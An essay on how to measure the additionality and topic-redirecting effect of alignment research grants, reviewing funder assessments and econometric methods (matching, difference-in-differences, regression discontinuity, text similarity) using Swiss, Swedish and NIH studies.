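Professors most often chose to enlarge their existing work, and larger grants made that choice more common. Myers and Tham's estimates imply that a $2 million grant, compared with one of $100,000, raised the share choosing it by about 8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing less related projects by about 5. The decrease could be due to chance after correcting for the number of effects tested. Longer grants made all professors less concerned with speed, but made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

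All of these effects are small. For changes in grant size or length of 15 to 30%, which Myers and Tham consider realistic, the probability of choosing a given strategy moved by only one or two percentage points. They conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than what winners do. A second exercise supports this, since the average professor would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year.

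If this holds for alignment, doubling award sizes would do little to turn winners towards new subjects, and funders who want newcomers would do better to attract different applicants. But the professors could spend their hypothetical money on anything, whereas a call restricts the topic. The most popular choice, enlarging existing projects, may not be open to a cryptographer who has no alignment project. The survey also can't show how much of the funded work would be additional, because respondents had to pick two changes and couldn't answer that the grant would make no difference.

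Only 3.3% of the 131,672 people invited completed the survey, but Myers and Tham found little sign that the low response rate distorted the results of the preference exercise. They had offered random combinations of incentives and reminders, which raised completion from about 1.9% to 4.5%, and they used that variation to test whether reluctant respondents answered differently. They also compared reported salaries with public records where they could, and found a correlation of about 0.75. Respondents who report their pay fairly accurately are probably paying attention, but they may still predict poorly what they would do with $2 million.

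The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Among Fast Grants recipients, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. When Myers and Tham asked professors about receiving one additional grant, only a third listed work less related to their current research among their two main changes. The two groups of scientists differ, but so do the offers. Evaluators who want to know whether a call redirected anyone should describe the actual call in their questions, including its topics and the amounts of money offered.

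### What funders' reviews measured

Funders of alignment research have mostly relied on staff judgement. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the first alignment call a year and a half after its projects began. Its judgements come mainly from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI administer the call, and Howie Lempel, who had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for it. They drew on brief reviews of the projects and some first-year reports, and FLI's staff read the text before publication.

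Unusually for a funder, Open Philanthropy tried to judge both whether the projects were successful and whether they would have happened without the call. It thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed good enough for it to consider funding directly and unlikely to have happened without the call. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been "somewhat likely" to do similar work anyway, and at least some of six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead. Up to 14 projects might therefore not have needed the call. Dewey had fairly low confidence in these assessments, and Open Philanthropy did not report asking the teams what they would have done.

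The note is more convincing about Open Philanthropy's own contribution, because the review panel had ranked the projects at the time. About eight of the funded projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant, and six of these later seemed to be going fairly well. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and now Anthropic's chief executive, had also argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced and four won grants, and staff believed that those four would probably have been eliminated early without him. The panel's ranking is better evidence than a recollection, but it shows only which projects the panel would have dropped without the grant, and the panel might have kept some of the eight by trimming other budgets. It doesn't show whether the teams would have found money elsewhere.

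Open Philanthropy also credits the call with prompting AI researchers in adjacent fields to consider what they might do on safety, and with making the subject more legitimate. The evidence for this is weak. Open Philanthropy cites FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended, which measures activity without any comparison, and acknowledges that it is uncertain about the size of the benefit. A survey of the applicants behind the call's more than 250 unsuccessful applications could have tested the claim, but Open Philanthropy does not mention one.

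However, according to the note, staff had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. They were also surprised that many three-year projects had budgets averaging only about $60,000 a year, less than they expected one graduate student to cost. Some of those teams probably had low costs, but others may have paid for much of the work with existing money, in which case the grant added less than it appears to have added from the project list.

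Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, measured success. The Long-Term Future Fund was a pooled fund that made many small grants, often to individuals, for work on AI risk and other long-term concerns. Sempere, who did not run the fund, looked at the grants from its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds at least two years later. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google and two community forums, and rated 23 grants worth $803,650:

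| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The success rate depends on how one counts the six grants with too little information to judge. Eleven of all 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations, but they received only 40% of the money. Among the 17 grants with enough information, the share is 65%. Sempere himself gives a figure of 30 to 40%. When he followed up on some grants with no visible results, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing online is weak evidence that a grant failed. He kept most of the individual assessments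 private to avoid harming people, so outsiders can't check them.

None of these ratings measures what the money changed. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But Miles already had a channel and about $12,000 a year from supporters. Sempere noticed the problem and raised his estimate of the cost per view from 7 cents to about 30 cents to allow for the other income. This adjustment divides credit for the videos between the grant and that income, but additionality depends on how many videos Miles would have made without the grant. The other published example is closer to evidence of additionality, though it relies on the recipient's own claim. The organiser of a community centre in Moscow received a $50,000 grant and told Sempere two years later that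 it had kept the centre going until 2020, after which the centre could support itself.

Sempere's most useful observation for a funder is also the easiest to misread. Grantees who had already done similar work did much better, which suggested to him that people pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it and later get paid. A funder that learned to pick such people would raise its success rate. It might lower its additionality at the same time, since someone who has worked on a problem without pay is more likely than most to continue without a grant. (The grant could still let that person work full time.)

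EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a greater focus on AI. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other opportunities, that some grants created legal difficulties and that many more funders work on AI safety now than in 2017. It does not assess what the grants achieved or what would have happened without them. Lundin, who leads the new fund, reports more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million and calls the old fund "highly impactful", but offers no outcome data. A survey of rejected applicants could test the additionality claim that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs.

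The charity evaluator Giving What We Can assessed the old fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that this assessment can't support a decision about the new fund, because the team and scope have changed. The closing announcement similarly says that the old fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Past additionality would be just as hard to transfer to the new fund, because it also depended on how few other funders there were in 2017.

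Lundin promises public reports with impact assessments, initially every quarter, and expects the first before the end of 2026. Alignment funders do not seem to have published a survey asking their 2025 and 2026 grantees or fellows what they would otherwise have done, so even a short one would help. When the old fund closed, its managers moved nearly all of its applications, with applicants' permission, to Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders can consider the same project and split the cost. An evaluator with access could see which projects found another funder and then ask the remaining applicants whether they went ahead anyway.

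## Comparing funded with rejected applicants

An evaluator who has the names of rejected applicants can count what they published after losing and compare it with what the winners published. The trouble is that panels try to pick the people who will do the most, so the winners would probably have published more than the losers even if the funder had paid nobody. The raw gap mixes two things:

*W₁ − L₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₀ − L₀)*

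*W₁* is the average number of papers the winners wrote after the award, *L₀* is the losers' average over the same years, and *W₀* is the unobservable average the winners would have had without the grant. *W₁ − W₀* is the funding effect and *W₀ − L₀* is selection. In a hypothetical call, winners average six papers and losers three. If the winners would have averaged five without the grant, the grant caused one paper of the gap and selection accounts for the other two.

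Selection can also make a grant look harmful. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, followed 775 researchers who applied to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for joint research between institutions. The losers were already publishing more before they applied. In the five years after applying, winners averaged 36.3 papers and losers 38.6, so a raw comparison would make winning appear to reduce each researcher's output by about two papers.

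### Matching on past record

One repair is to pair each winner with a rejected applicant who looked the same before the decision. The estimate is the average gap within the pairs:

*E = (1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ − Cᵢ)*

*E* is the estimated effect, *N* is the number of winners, *Yᵢ* is the number of papers winner *i* wrote after the award, and *Cᵢ* is the number her match wrote over the same period. Σ sums over all the winners.

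Few rejected applicants will resemble a winner in seniority, field, papers and citations all at once. Evaluators therefore often reduce these characteristics to one number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with that record wins. A common way to estimate it is a logit regression:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …*

where *p* is the propensity score, ln is the natural logarithm, each *X* is a characteristic such as years since first publication, and *a* and the *b*s are numbers fitted to the actual decisions. If Ines's record gives her a score of 0.3, her match is a rejected applicant whose score is also close to 0.3, even if that person has fewer papers and more citations.

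Ayoubi and colleagues used matching to study applying as well as winning, so they needed scientists who could have applied to SINERGIA but did not. The 775 researchers who applied had joined applications 1,060 times in total, and each time was given one match from 25,715 scientists at twelve Swiss universities. Applicants had published an average of 32.5 papers in the previous five years and their matches 30.6, in journals of almost the same average standing. Applicants still read more widely, having cited an average of 131 different journals compared with about 115 for their matches. When Ayoubi and colleagues matched only on the number of journals cited, the groups differed on most of the other characteristics.

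Matching assumes that funded and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, have done equally well without the grant. A balance table can't confirm this, because it covers only recorded characteristics. A somewhat stricter test is to leave one pre-grant year of publications out of the matching and check whether matched applicants had similar publication records that year. If the funded applicants were already ahead, the grant can't have caused that difference.

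The assumption that applicants with similar records are otherwise comparable is hard to believe for alignment calls. A doctoral student with two preprints resembles hundreds of other students on paper, and the panel may have picked her because her research plan was much better than theirs. An evaluator who has only CVs can't see that difference. Reviewers' scores would help, but many early-career applicants would still have very little record to match on.

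### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels. It subtracts the losers' change over time from the winners' change:

*Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Wᵢ + β₂Aₜ + β₃(Wᵢ × Aₜ) + εᵢₜ*

*Yᵢₜ* is the number of papers by researcher *i* in period *t*. *Wᵢ* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, *Aₜ* is 1 after the decision and 0 before it, and *εᵢₜ* is everything else that affects a researcher's output. The averages that Ayoubi and colleagues report for SINERGIA show what the βs mean:

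| Average papers per researcher | Five years before | Five years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winners | 30.2 | 36.3 | +6.1 |
| Rejected applicants | 34.3 | 38.6 | +4.3 |
| Matched non-applicants | 30.6 | 30.4 | −0.2 |

In this comparison, *β₀* is the rejected applicants' starting level (34.3 papers), *β₁* is how far winners' starting level differed from it (−4.1), and *β₂* is the change among rejected applicants (4.3). The funding effect is *β₃*, the additional change among winners, which is a small gain of about 1.8 papers. Comparing only the two groups' later output would make funding look harmful, because winners started lower.

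That gain could easily be due to chance. Ayoubi and colleagues' own regression, which uses logarithms and controls for the quality and size of the application, estimates it at about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5% to 13%. They conclude that winning had no significant effect on individual productivity, though it made researchers 17 percentage points more likely to publish with their co-applicants. The interval is wide enough to include effects that a funder would care about. A typical team of four asked for 1.67 million Swiss francs, or about 400,000 each, which is not much for professors who already publish six papers a year.

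The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the grant, the winners' output would have changed by as much as the losers' did. An evaluator can check this by plotting both groups' output for several years before the call. If winners were publishing one, two and then three papers a year while losers stayed at two, the winners would probably have pulled further ahead without any money. Ayoubi and colleagues ran a formal version of this test, and their sample passed.

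Difference-in-differences assumes that funded and rejected applicants would have followed the same trend without the grant, and this assumption is most likely to fail for young researchers. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners of Russian grants in medicine with unsuccessful applicants and found no additional increase in articles or citations among the winners. Combining these results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small advantage for winners, but the paper attributes it to young scientists who already published often and were maturing anyway. Alignment calls attract many people at this stage, and panels presumably favor applicants whose output is already rising, so the estimated effect of the grant could include growth that was already under way.

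### Regression discontinuity

If a funder ranks proposals by score and pays for them in order until the money runs out, the last winner and the first loser may differ by a fraction of a point. Regression discontinuity compares applicants on either side of that line:

*Yᵢ = α + τFᵢ + β(Sᵢ − c) + γFᵢ(Sᵢ − c) + εᵢ*

*Yᵢ* is again the number of papers after the decision, *Sᵢ* is the applicant's score, *c* is the cutoff, and *Fᵢ* is 1 for funded applicants and 0 for the rest. *α* is the expected output of an unfunded applicant exactly at the cutoff. *β* is how fast output rises with the score below the cutoff, *γ* is how much that slope changes above it, and *εᵢ* is everything else that affects output. *τ* is the effect of funding, which is the jump in expected output at the cutoff. The evaluator includes only applicants with scores within a distance *h* of the cutoff, because a proposal that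 scored 3 out of 10 is a poor comparison for one that scored 7.

In an invented example, a call funds every proposal that scores at least 7. Funded applicants average 4.5 papers and rejected applicants average 2.0, a raw gap of 2.5. Near the cutoff, the fitted averages are 3.4 for funded applicants and 2.9 for rejected ones, so the estimated effect of funding is 0.5 papers, a fifth of the raw gap.

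The key assumption is that only funding changes abruptly at the cutoff. The evaluator checks this by running the same equation on papers written before the call, where *τ* should be close to zero. A cluster of scores just above the cutoff is another warning, since it suggests that reviewers raised the scores of applicants they favoured.

Funders often depart from the ranking. The evaluator can still use the cutoff if landing above it makes funding much more likely, by dividing one jump by another:

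*effect of a grant = jump in average papers ÷ jump in the share funded*

If the share of applicants funded rises from 20% just below the line to 70% just above it, the jump of 0.5 papers per applicant comes from the additional 50% who were funded, so those grants caused about one paper each. This version also assumes that crossing the line affects output only through the money.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied this idea to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. They studied all applications for the agency's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000, whether funded or not. NIH reviewers score each application, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. Jacob and Lefgren therefore used an application's position relative to the cutoff to predict whether it won, then related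 this predicted funding to later publications, a method economists call instrumental variables. Winning a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. An ordinary regression produced a similar estimate.

The 7% result is compatible with the Swiss result because it lies well inside the Swiss confidence interval. But both studies count papers on any subject. If a grant moved all of Ines's work from medical imaging to alignment without changing the number of papers she published, both would show an effect of zero, even though the funder had got the alignment work it paid for.

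Many calls have no usable cutoff. SINERGIA graded applications from 1 to 6 and funded everything above 4 and nothing below it. It then chose among the 4s in a second discussion that produced no ranking. Ayoubi and colleagues could therefore only narrow their comparison to applications graded 3 or 4, and the results were similar to those of their main analysis. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of a US postdoctoral training programme, notes that many agencies let staff and institute leaders depart from reviewers' recommendations, and concludes that regression discontinuity does not fit many funding processes.

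Alignment funders also use discretion, as Open Philanthropy's adviser did in the first alignment call. In the Alignment Project, teams rewrote their plans after being shortlisted, so any score given earlier describes a different proposal from the one the AI Security Institute funded. The project also shortlisted only 101 teams, so very few were near any cutoff.

Where a cutoff exists, the estimate applies to applicants near it. The estimate is useful to a donor considering funding another dozen grants, which would go to the proposals that just missed the cutoff. It may be a poor guide to what the call's best project would have done without the money.

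### When rejected applicants find other money

Jacob and Lefgren estimate that a $1.7 million NIH grant produces only one additional paper. They attribute this small effect to a competitive funding market, in which researchers who lose an NIH grant shift to another source. If so, the difference in total funding between winners and losers was smaller than the $1.7 million award. If other funders replaced 60% of what the losers missed (an invented figure), winners had only $680,000 more to spend, and that is what the additional paper cost. Jacob and Lefgren warn that their estimate understates the effect of funding because of outside funding they could not observe.

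The result is consistent with other funders having replaced the lost grants, but doesn't prove that they did. Established laboratories near the cutoff may instead have had enough money already, so another grant added little. In that case, more money would do little for established alignment groups either. But if other funders replaced the lost grants, research money may matter a great deal even though the comparison doesn't show it. Telling these explanations apart requires data on the rejected applicants' later funding.

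Suppose an alignment call rejects 100 applicants just below its cutoff, and 40 of them then win alignment grants elsewhere. With invented outputs:

| Group | Alignment papers each |
| --- | --- |
| Winners just above the cutoff | 3 |
| 40 rejected applicants funded elsewhere | 3 |
| 60 rejected applicants without alignment money | 1 |
| All 100 rejected applicants | 1.8 |

The regression discontinuity gives 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 papers, which is the effect of this funder's decision on its own applicants. The effect of having alignment money from anyone is 2 papers. If *D* is the measured difference and *r* is the share of losers who find alignment funding elsewhere, then

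*effect of alignment money = D ÷ (1 − r)*

which here is 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2. The formula assumes that the other grants are as large and as useful as the ones in the call, and that the people who get them would have gained as much as anyone else.

An evaluator should keep every rejected applicant in the main estimate and report the adjusted figure beside it. Dropping the 40 who found other funding, and comparing winners only with the rejected applicants who got nothing, would usually exaggerate the effect. Other funders would normally pick the strongest rejected applicants, and those left over would be weaker than the winners even without any grants. In the invented example, dropping the 40 also gives 2, but only because they are no better than the 60.

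When the AI Security Institute decides on its own budget, it can start from the estimate of 1.2 papers and add whatever research other funders support with the money it saves them. A group of funders asking whether alignment grants as a whole produce research should use the estimate of 2 papers, with *r* counting only money meant for alignment. If a rejected applicant continues the work on a departmental salary or a general computer-science grant, that work is part of what would happen without alignment funding. Rejected applicants who join a frontier laboratory should be counted separately, because they may do a lot of alignment research and publish little of it.

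There seems to be no good estimate of *r* for alignment, and *r* is probably changing. Lightcone Commons lets several funders see the same project, which should help good projects find money after one funder rejects them. It will also make each funder's grants look less effective when its funded applicants are compared with its rejected ones.

### When applying changes the losers too

In the SINERGIA table, rejected applicants gained 4.3 papers, while matched non-applicants lost 0.2. If applying caused that difference, it added about 4.5 papers per rejected applicant, more than twice the further gain from winning. Comparing only funded and rejected applicants would not have shown this difference, because both groups applied.

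Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that applicants published 43% more papers than non-applicants over the five years, in journals with a 7% higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited). They believe that applying caused the difference. Each of the applicants' papers received 33% fewer citations, which Ayoubi and colleagues attribute to researchers moving into fields where they weren't yet known. They suggest that advertising a call more widely could be as efficient as adding money to it.

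The 43% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is a difference of 0.43 in logarithms, which converts to 54%, but in the plain averages applicants were only 5.3 papers, or about 16%, ahead of their matches. The two results differ so much because logarithms give more weight to large proportional drops, such as from ten papers to two. In the regression, applicants' log output rose by 0.18 and non-applicants' fell by 0.25. More than half of the estimated benefit of applying is therefore a decline among people who didn't apply, which counts as a benefit only if applicants would otherwise have declined in the same way.

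There are good reasons to doubt that they would. A professor who intends to retire or become a dean has little reason to write a five-year research plan, and her publication record doesn't yet show that intention. Some of the matches may also have been less productive researchers who were matched at the end of an unusually good period and then returned to their usual output.

Ayoubi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the half of the pairs with the closest propensity scores and got a slightly larger estimate, so loose matching is probably not the problem. They also used two outside factors to predict who would apply, US funding for the researcher's discipline and earlier SINERGIA applications by people in her network, and again found a positive effect on publications. But this method works only if the two factors affect publications solely through the decision to apply, and researchers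 in a discipline with plenty of US funding may well publish more whether or not they apply.

When Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin summarised the study for the LSE Impact Blog, a reader objected that some underlying trait might explain both applying and publishing. The three replied by pointing to these checks. They accept in the paper that remaining selection could shrink the effect but not reverse it. That is fair, but the effect could still shrink to almost nothing.

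An alignment version of the Swiss study would face a worse selection problem. The Swiss study counted papers of any kind, but an alignment funder wants to know about alignment papers, and applying to an alignment call is a sign of interest in alignment. Two machine-learning researchers with identical records may differ in this interest. Researchers who started an application but never submitted it would make a better comparison group than people who ignored the call, though some will have dropped out because they lost interest.

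Any application effect should also be larger when the application requires more thinking. Applying to SINERGIA involved relatively little administration, so most of the work went into planning the research, and Ayoubi and colleagues think this may partly explain their results. Someone whom Open Philanthropy turned down after a 300-word expression of interest probably gained very little. The 41 teams that the AI Security Institute shortlisted and then rejected are more like the SINERGIA applicants, because they had spent weeks on a full plan.

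### What an alignment funder would need to share

Public lists of grants are not enough for any of these methods. An evaluator would need at least the following records from the funder:

| Record | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| Every reviewer's score, the final ranking and any exceptions to it | Finding the cutoff and comparing applicants near it |
| Names of rejected applicants and the stage at which they lost | Following their later work, and separating short enquiries from full proposals |
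| Co-applicants on every proposal | Spotting people who lost with one team and won with another |
| Other grants held before the call and won after it | Matching, and estimating how much money other funders replaced |

The record of what rejected applicants did next will be incomplete, because funders rarely learn this. The evaluator will have to ask the applicants, or search other funders' grant lists and the acknowledgements in the applicants' papers.

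Privacy is an obstacle, but funders can overcome it. The Swiss National Science Foundation, which runs SINERGIA, contacted the applicants and gave them a chance to object before it passed their data to Ayoubi and colleagues. An alignment funder could do the same for calls it has already run.

A limited search found no published comparison of funded and rejected alignment applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes proposals that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, which are the cases a regression discontinuity design would compare. But the fund fictionalised the proposals to protect the applicants, so outsiders cannot find out what happened to them.

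The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, according to its payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. This implies roughly 550 rejections, which would be a large comparison group for this field, though the fund also supported work outside alignment. Even the public list of winners is incomplete because 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

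The Long-Term Future Fund may also have created a useful comparison by accident in 2023, when it was unsure of its future income and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its funding bar. An evaluator could compare those applicants with ones who had similar scores a few months earlier, when the fund could still pay. The comparison would be imperfect because the field changed between the two periods and some applicants apparently didn't know about the hold. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and received no reply. Applicants left waiting may have turned down other work in the hope of a grant, which would make them do worse than applicants who were rejected quickly.

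## Measuring whether researchers changed topic

Paper counts like those in the Swiss and NIH studies would miss a researcher's move from medical imaging to alignment. To detect such a move, an evaluator needs to measure topic similarity, meaning how close the researcher's papers are to the text of the call.

### Turning papers and a call into numbers

The simplest measures use subject headings, labels from a fixed list. The US National Library of Medicine assigns them to biomedical papers, and its indexing software can label any text, so an evaluator can label both a call and a paper and see which headings they share. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) tried the software on a call for tools to study the microbes in the human body. It assigned sensible headings such as "Metagenomics" and "Biofilms", but also "Goals" and "Bias". When he gave it the abstract of his own paper, which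 uses "elasticity" in the economic sense, it assigned a heading for the physical property of materials. Computer science also has subject codes, but they are too coarse to separate control evaluations from other work on language models.

Topic models avoid a fixed list by working out the topics from the papers themselves. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, used a topic model called latent semantic analysis to compare Swedish scientists' papers with a foundation's calls. They went through five steps:

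1. They joined the title and abstract of each paper, removed numbers, punctuation and very common words, and cut the remaining words to their stems, so that "aligned" and "aligning" count as one word.
2. They counted how often each word appeared in each paper, and gave more weight to words that few papers use.
3. They compressed this huge table of words into 200 topics, each a weighted combination of words that tend to appear together.
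4. They put the text of the call through the same model and calculated its similarity to every paper.
5. They averaged the scores of each scientist's papers for each year and smoothed the result over three years.

A common weight for the second step is the natural logarithm of the total number of papers divided by the number that contain the word. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 papers, "model" appears in 5,000 and "sabotage" in 10. Their weights are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 1,000 = 6.9, so one use of "sabotage" counts about ten times as much as one use of "model". The third step helps match synonyms, so a paper on the "oversight" of models can score well against a call for work on "supervision" if the two words usually appear near similar words.

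Text embeddings are a newer alternative. A neural network trained on a large amount of text turns each abstract into a list of several hundred numbers or more, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Embeddings are better at using context, which matters for a word like "alignment" because biologists also align DNA sequences. But the individual numbers have no plain meaning, so it is hard to tell why a paper scored 0.35 rather than 0.25. Different networks also produce different scores, so the evaluator should use the same one for every year.

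With topics or embeddings, the usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

*similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)*

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no topics. Embeddings can also produce negative scores. Suppose four fifths of a call's text is about control evaluations and one fifth is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. With medical imaging as a third topic, the call's list is (4, 1, 0). Before the call, one of Ines's five papers was about interpretability and four were about imaging, which gives (0, 1, 4). Her similarity to the call is 1 ÷ (√17 × √17), or 0.06. Her next five papers give (2, 1, 2), which raises her similarity to 9 ÷ (√17 × 3), or 0.73.

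Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the number of papers. If a grant let Ines double all three kinds of work, her score would stay at 0.73 even though she published twice as many papers on control evaluations, so an evaluator should also count the papers that score above some threshold.

For his main analysis, Myers used a measure related to cosine similarity that gives more weight to rare shared topics. All else equal, a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score. This would suit alignment, where sharing "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance on a test) with a call is much more informative about a paper than sharing "language models".

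Eligibility rules and budget limits should also be removed from the call's text, since no paper resembles them. A long list of topics is a bigger problem because it lowers the score of a paper about only one of them. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call named 21 areas, and if these had nothing in common, a paper entirely about one would score only 1 ÷ √21, or 0.22, against the whole call. Comparing each paper with each area separately and keeping the highest score avoids this. No version of the measure can, on its own, distinguish a change in a researcher's work from a change in wording.

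### A gap with three explanations

Here are invented similarity scores for an alignment call, averaged over the years before and after it:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winners | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Rejected applicants | 0.19 | 0.33 | +0.14 |
| Matched non-applicants | 0.18 | 0.22 | +0.04 |

Winners moved by 0.15, rejected applicants by 0.14, and non-applicants by 0.04, perhaps because the whole field was becoming more interested in alignment. Difference-in-differences compares winners with rejected applicants and gives a funding effect of just 0.01, so looking only at winners would overstate the effect of the grants. The gap of 0.10 between rejected applicants and non-applicants is harder to interpret.

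It could be an application effect. Writing the proposal may have given people ideas and collaborators that they kept after losing.

Applicants may already have been changing topic before the call. Someone who decides in January to work on control evaluations will apply when a call for them opens in July. The researcher she is matched with for comparison has the same publication record but never made that decision. Papers appear long after the decisions behind them, so the two can look identical until the call. In this case, the call attracted researchers who were already changing topic and did not cause the change.

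The rejected applicants may instead have found money elsewhere. That wouldn't rule out an application effect, because another funder may have paid for a plan that exists only because of the first call. But the plan might not have been enough without funding.

Some of the evidence that would separate these explanations is cheap to collect. Dated drafts and code can show whether a project began before the call. The evaluator can also split the rejected applicants by their later funding. Suppose 40 out of 100 found alignment money elsewhere and moved by 0.26, while the other 60 moved by 0.06, which gives the same average of 0.14. The 60 moved only 0.02 further than non-applicants, so applying seems to have done little for people who stayed unfunded. (Other funders may have picked the most committed applicants, so this wouldn't prove that the money made the difference.)

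### Winners and losers in Sweden

The invented numbers resemble what Mancuso and Broström (2026) found in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, a study of the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which issues calls on topics it chooses in science, engineering and medicine. Winners and rejected applicants moved toward the call's topic at a similar rate, and applicants as a whole moved further than comparable scientists who had not applied.

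The 2023 working paper covers all 21 of the foundation's main calls from 2011 to 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 winners. For each call, Mancuso and Broström listed the scientists in Sweden who were publishing in the same subjects and could have applied, which gave about 155,000 pairs of a non-applicant and a call. They then matched applicants to non-applicants on seniority, gender, past publications and how similar their work was to the call in each of the previous five years.

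Over the following five years, rejected applicants moved toward the call by 0.116 standard deviations more than their matches. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are across scientists.) Winners moved 0.016 less than rejected applicants, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.04 (the standard error is about 0.03). Even the top of that range is little more than a third of the movement among rejected applicants. If the two groups were comparable, this is a fairly precise estimate that funding had almost no effect on topics.

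The shift among rejected applicants was also modest. The regression's starting level suggests that applicants and their matches were already about two thirds of a standard deviation closer to the call than the average scientist in the pool. Most of applicants' similarity to the call therefore came from who applied rather than from any later change.

Mancuso and Broström think that winners might have published extra papers on other subjects, which would have lowered their average similarity. They checked and found no significant difference in output. But they estimate that winners published 0.88 more papers, with a standard error of 1.47, so they could have missed a gain of three papers. Counting only the papers close to the call would be a better test.

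They favour the view that preparing an application gives people ideas and contacts, and that most applicants can then find other money. They liken a call to a prize, which rewards people who are already well placed and motivates those who don't win, so they suggest that funders might relax their control over what grantees do. That may be true for small changes, but the comparison can't show what would happen if the grants became much smaller or stopped. Few people would write a proposal for no money, and the rejected applicants may have depended on other funders who did pay.

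There is some evidence that applicants were already moving toward the topic before they applied. The foundation's panel screened out about half of the applications before external review. If writing a good proposal changes a researcher's direction, the applicants who were screened out should have shifted much less than those who were reviewed. In a draft table in the working paper, the shifts are 0.118 standard deviations for those screened out and 0.141 for those reviewed. The small difference is consistent with both groups having been interested in the topic before they wrote their proposals. This evidence is weak, though, because the applicants who were screened out may have worked just as hard on their proposals.

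Mancuso and Broström argue that scientists have less room to propose work already under way when the funder sets the topic. This argument is more persuasive for a narrow call than for one with 21 areas. In their 2026 article, they say they have not definitively separated the effect of the call from selection.

### Targeted grants in the United States and Britain

Myers, who later surveyed professors with Tham, got a different result in a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Winners of these calls published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives. The change faded after four to five years.

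Myers removed much of the selection by comparing equally good NIH proposals that had different chances of winning. NIH reviewers judge proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes organised mostly by disease. A proposal can therefore have a better chance than an equally good one because its institute has more money that year.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change direction. For each call, he knew how much funding was available, how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and who applied. From this he could work out how much more money it took to attract scientists whose work was further from the topic. By this estimate, a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change of direction, far more than any common NIH grant pays. Even small changes looked expensive. According to Myers's appendix, scientists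 would want about four times the expected funding to accept a next project that was one standard deviation less similar to their last one. In his example of a change that size, a virologist would still mostly be testing vaccines.

The $4 million is not the cost of each convert. Myers describes 30% changes as common in his data, so scientists must often make them for reasons other than grant money. The price also describes scientists in general, whereas a call needs only the few who will change topic for less money. NIH staff told him that they write targeted calls partly to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, so some of the price may reflect topics that scientists had avoided for good reason. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, and he concludes in *The Elasticity of Science* that this may more than offset the additional cost of targeted research.

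*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) also found a change of topic among scientists who received clean energy funding from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF). After funding, their papers became more similar to the topic of the grant than the papers of matched controls did. The difference was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists from other fields, and smaller for NSF's general calls.

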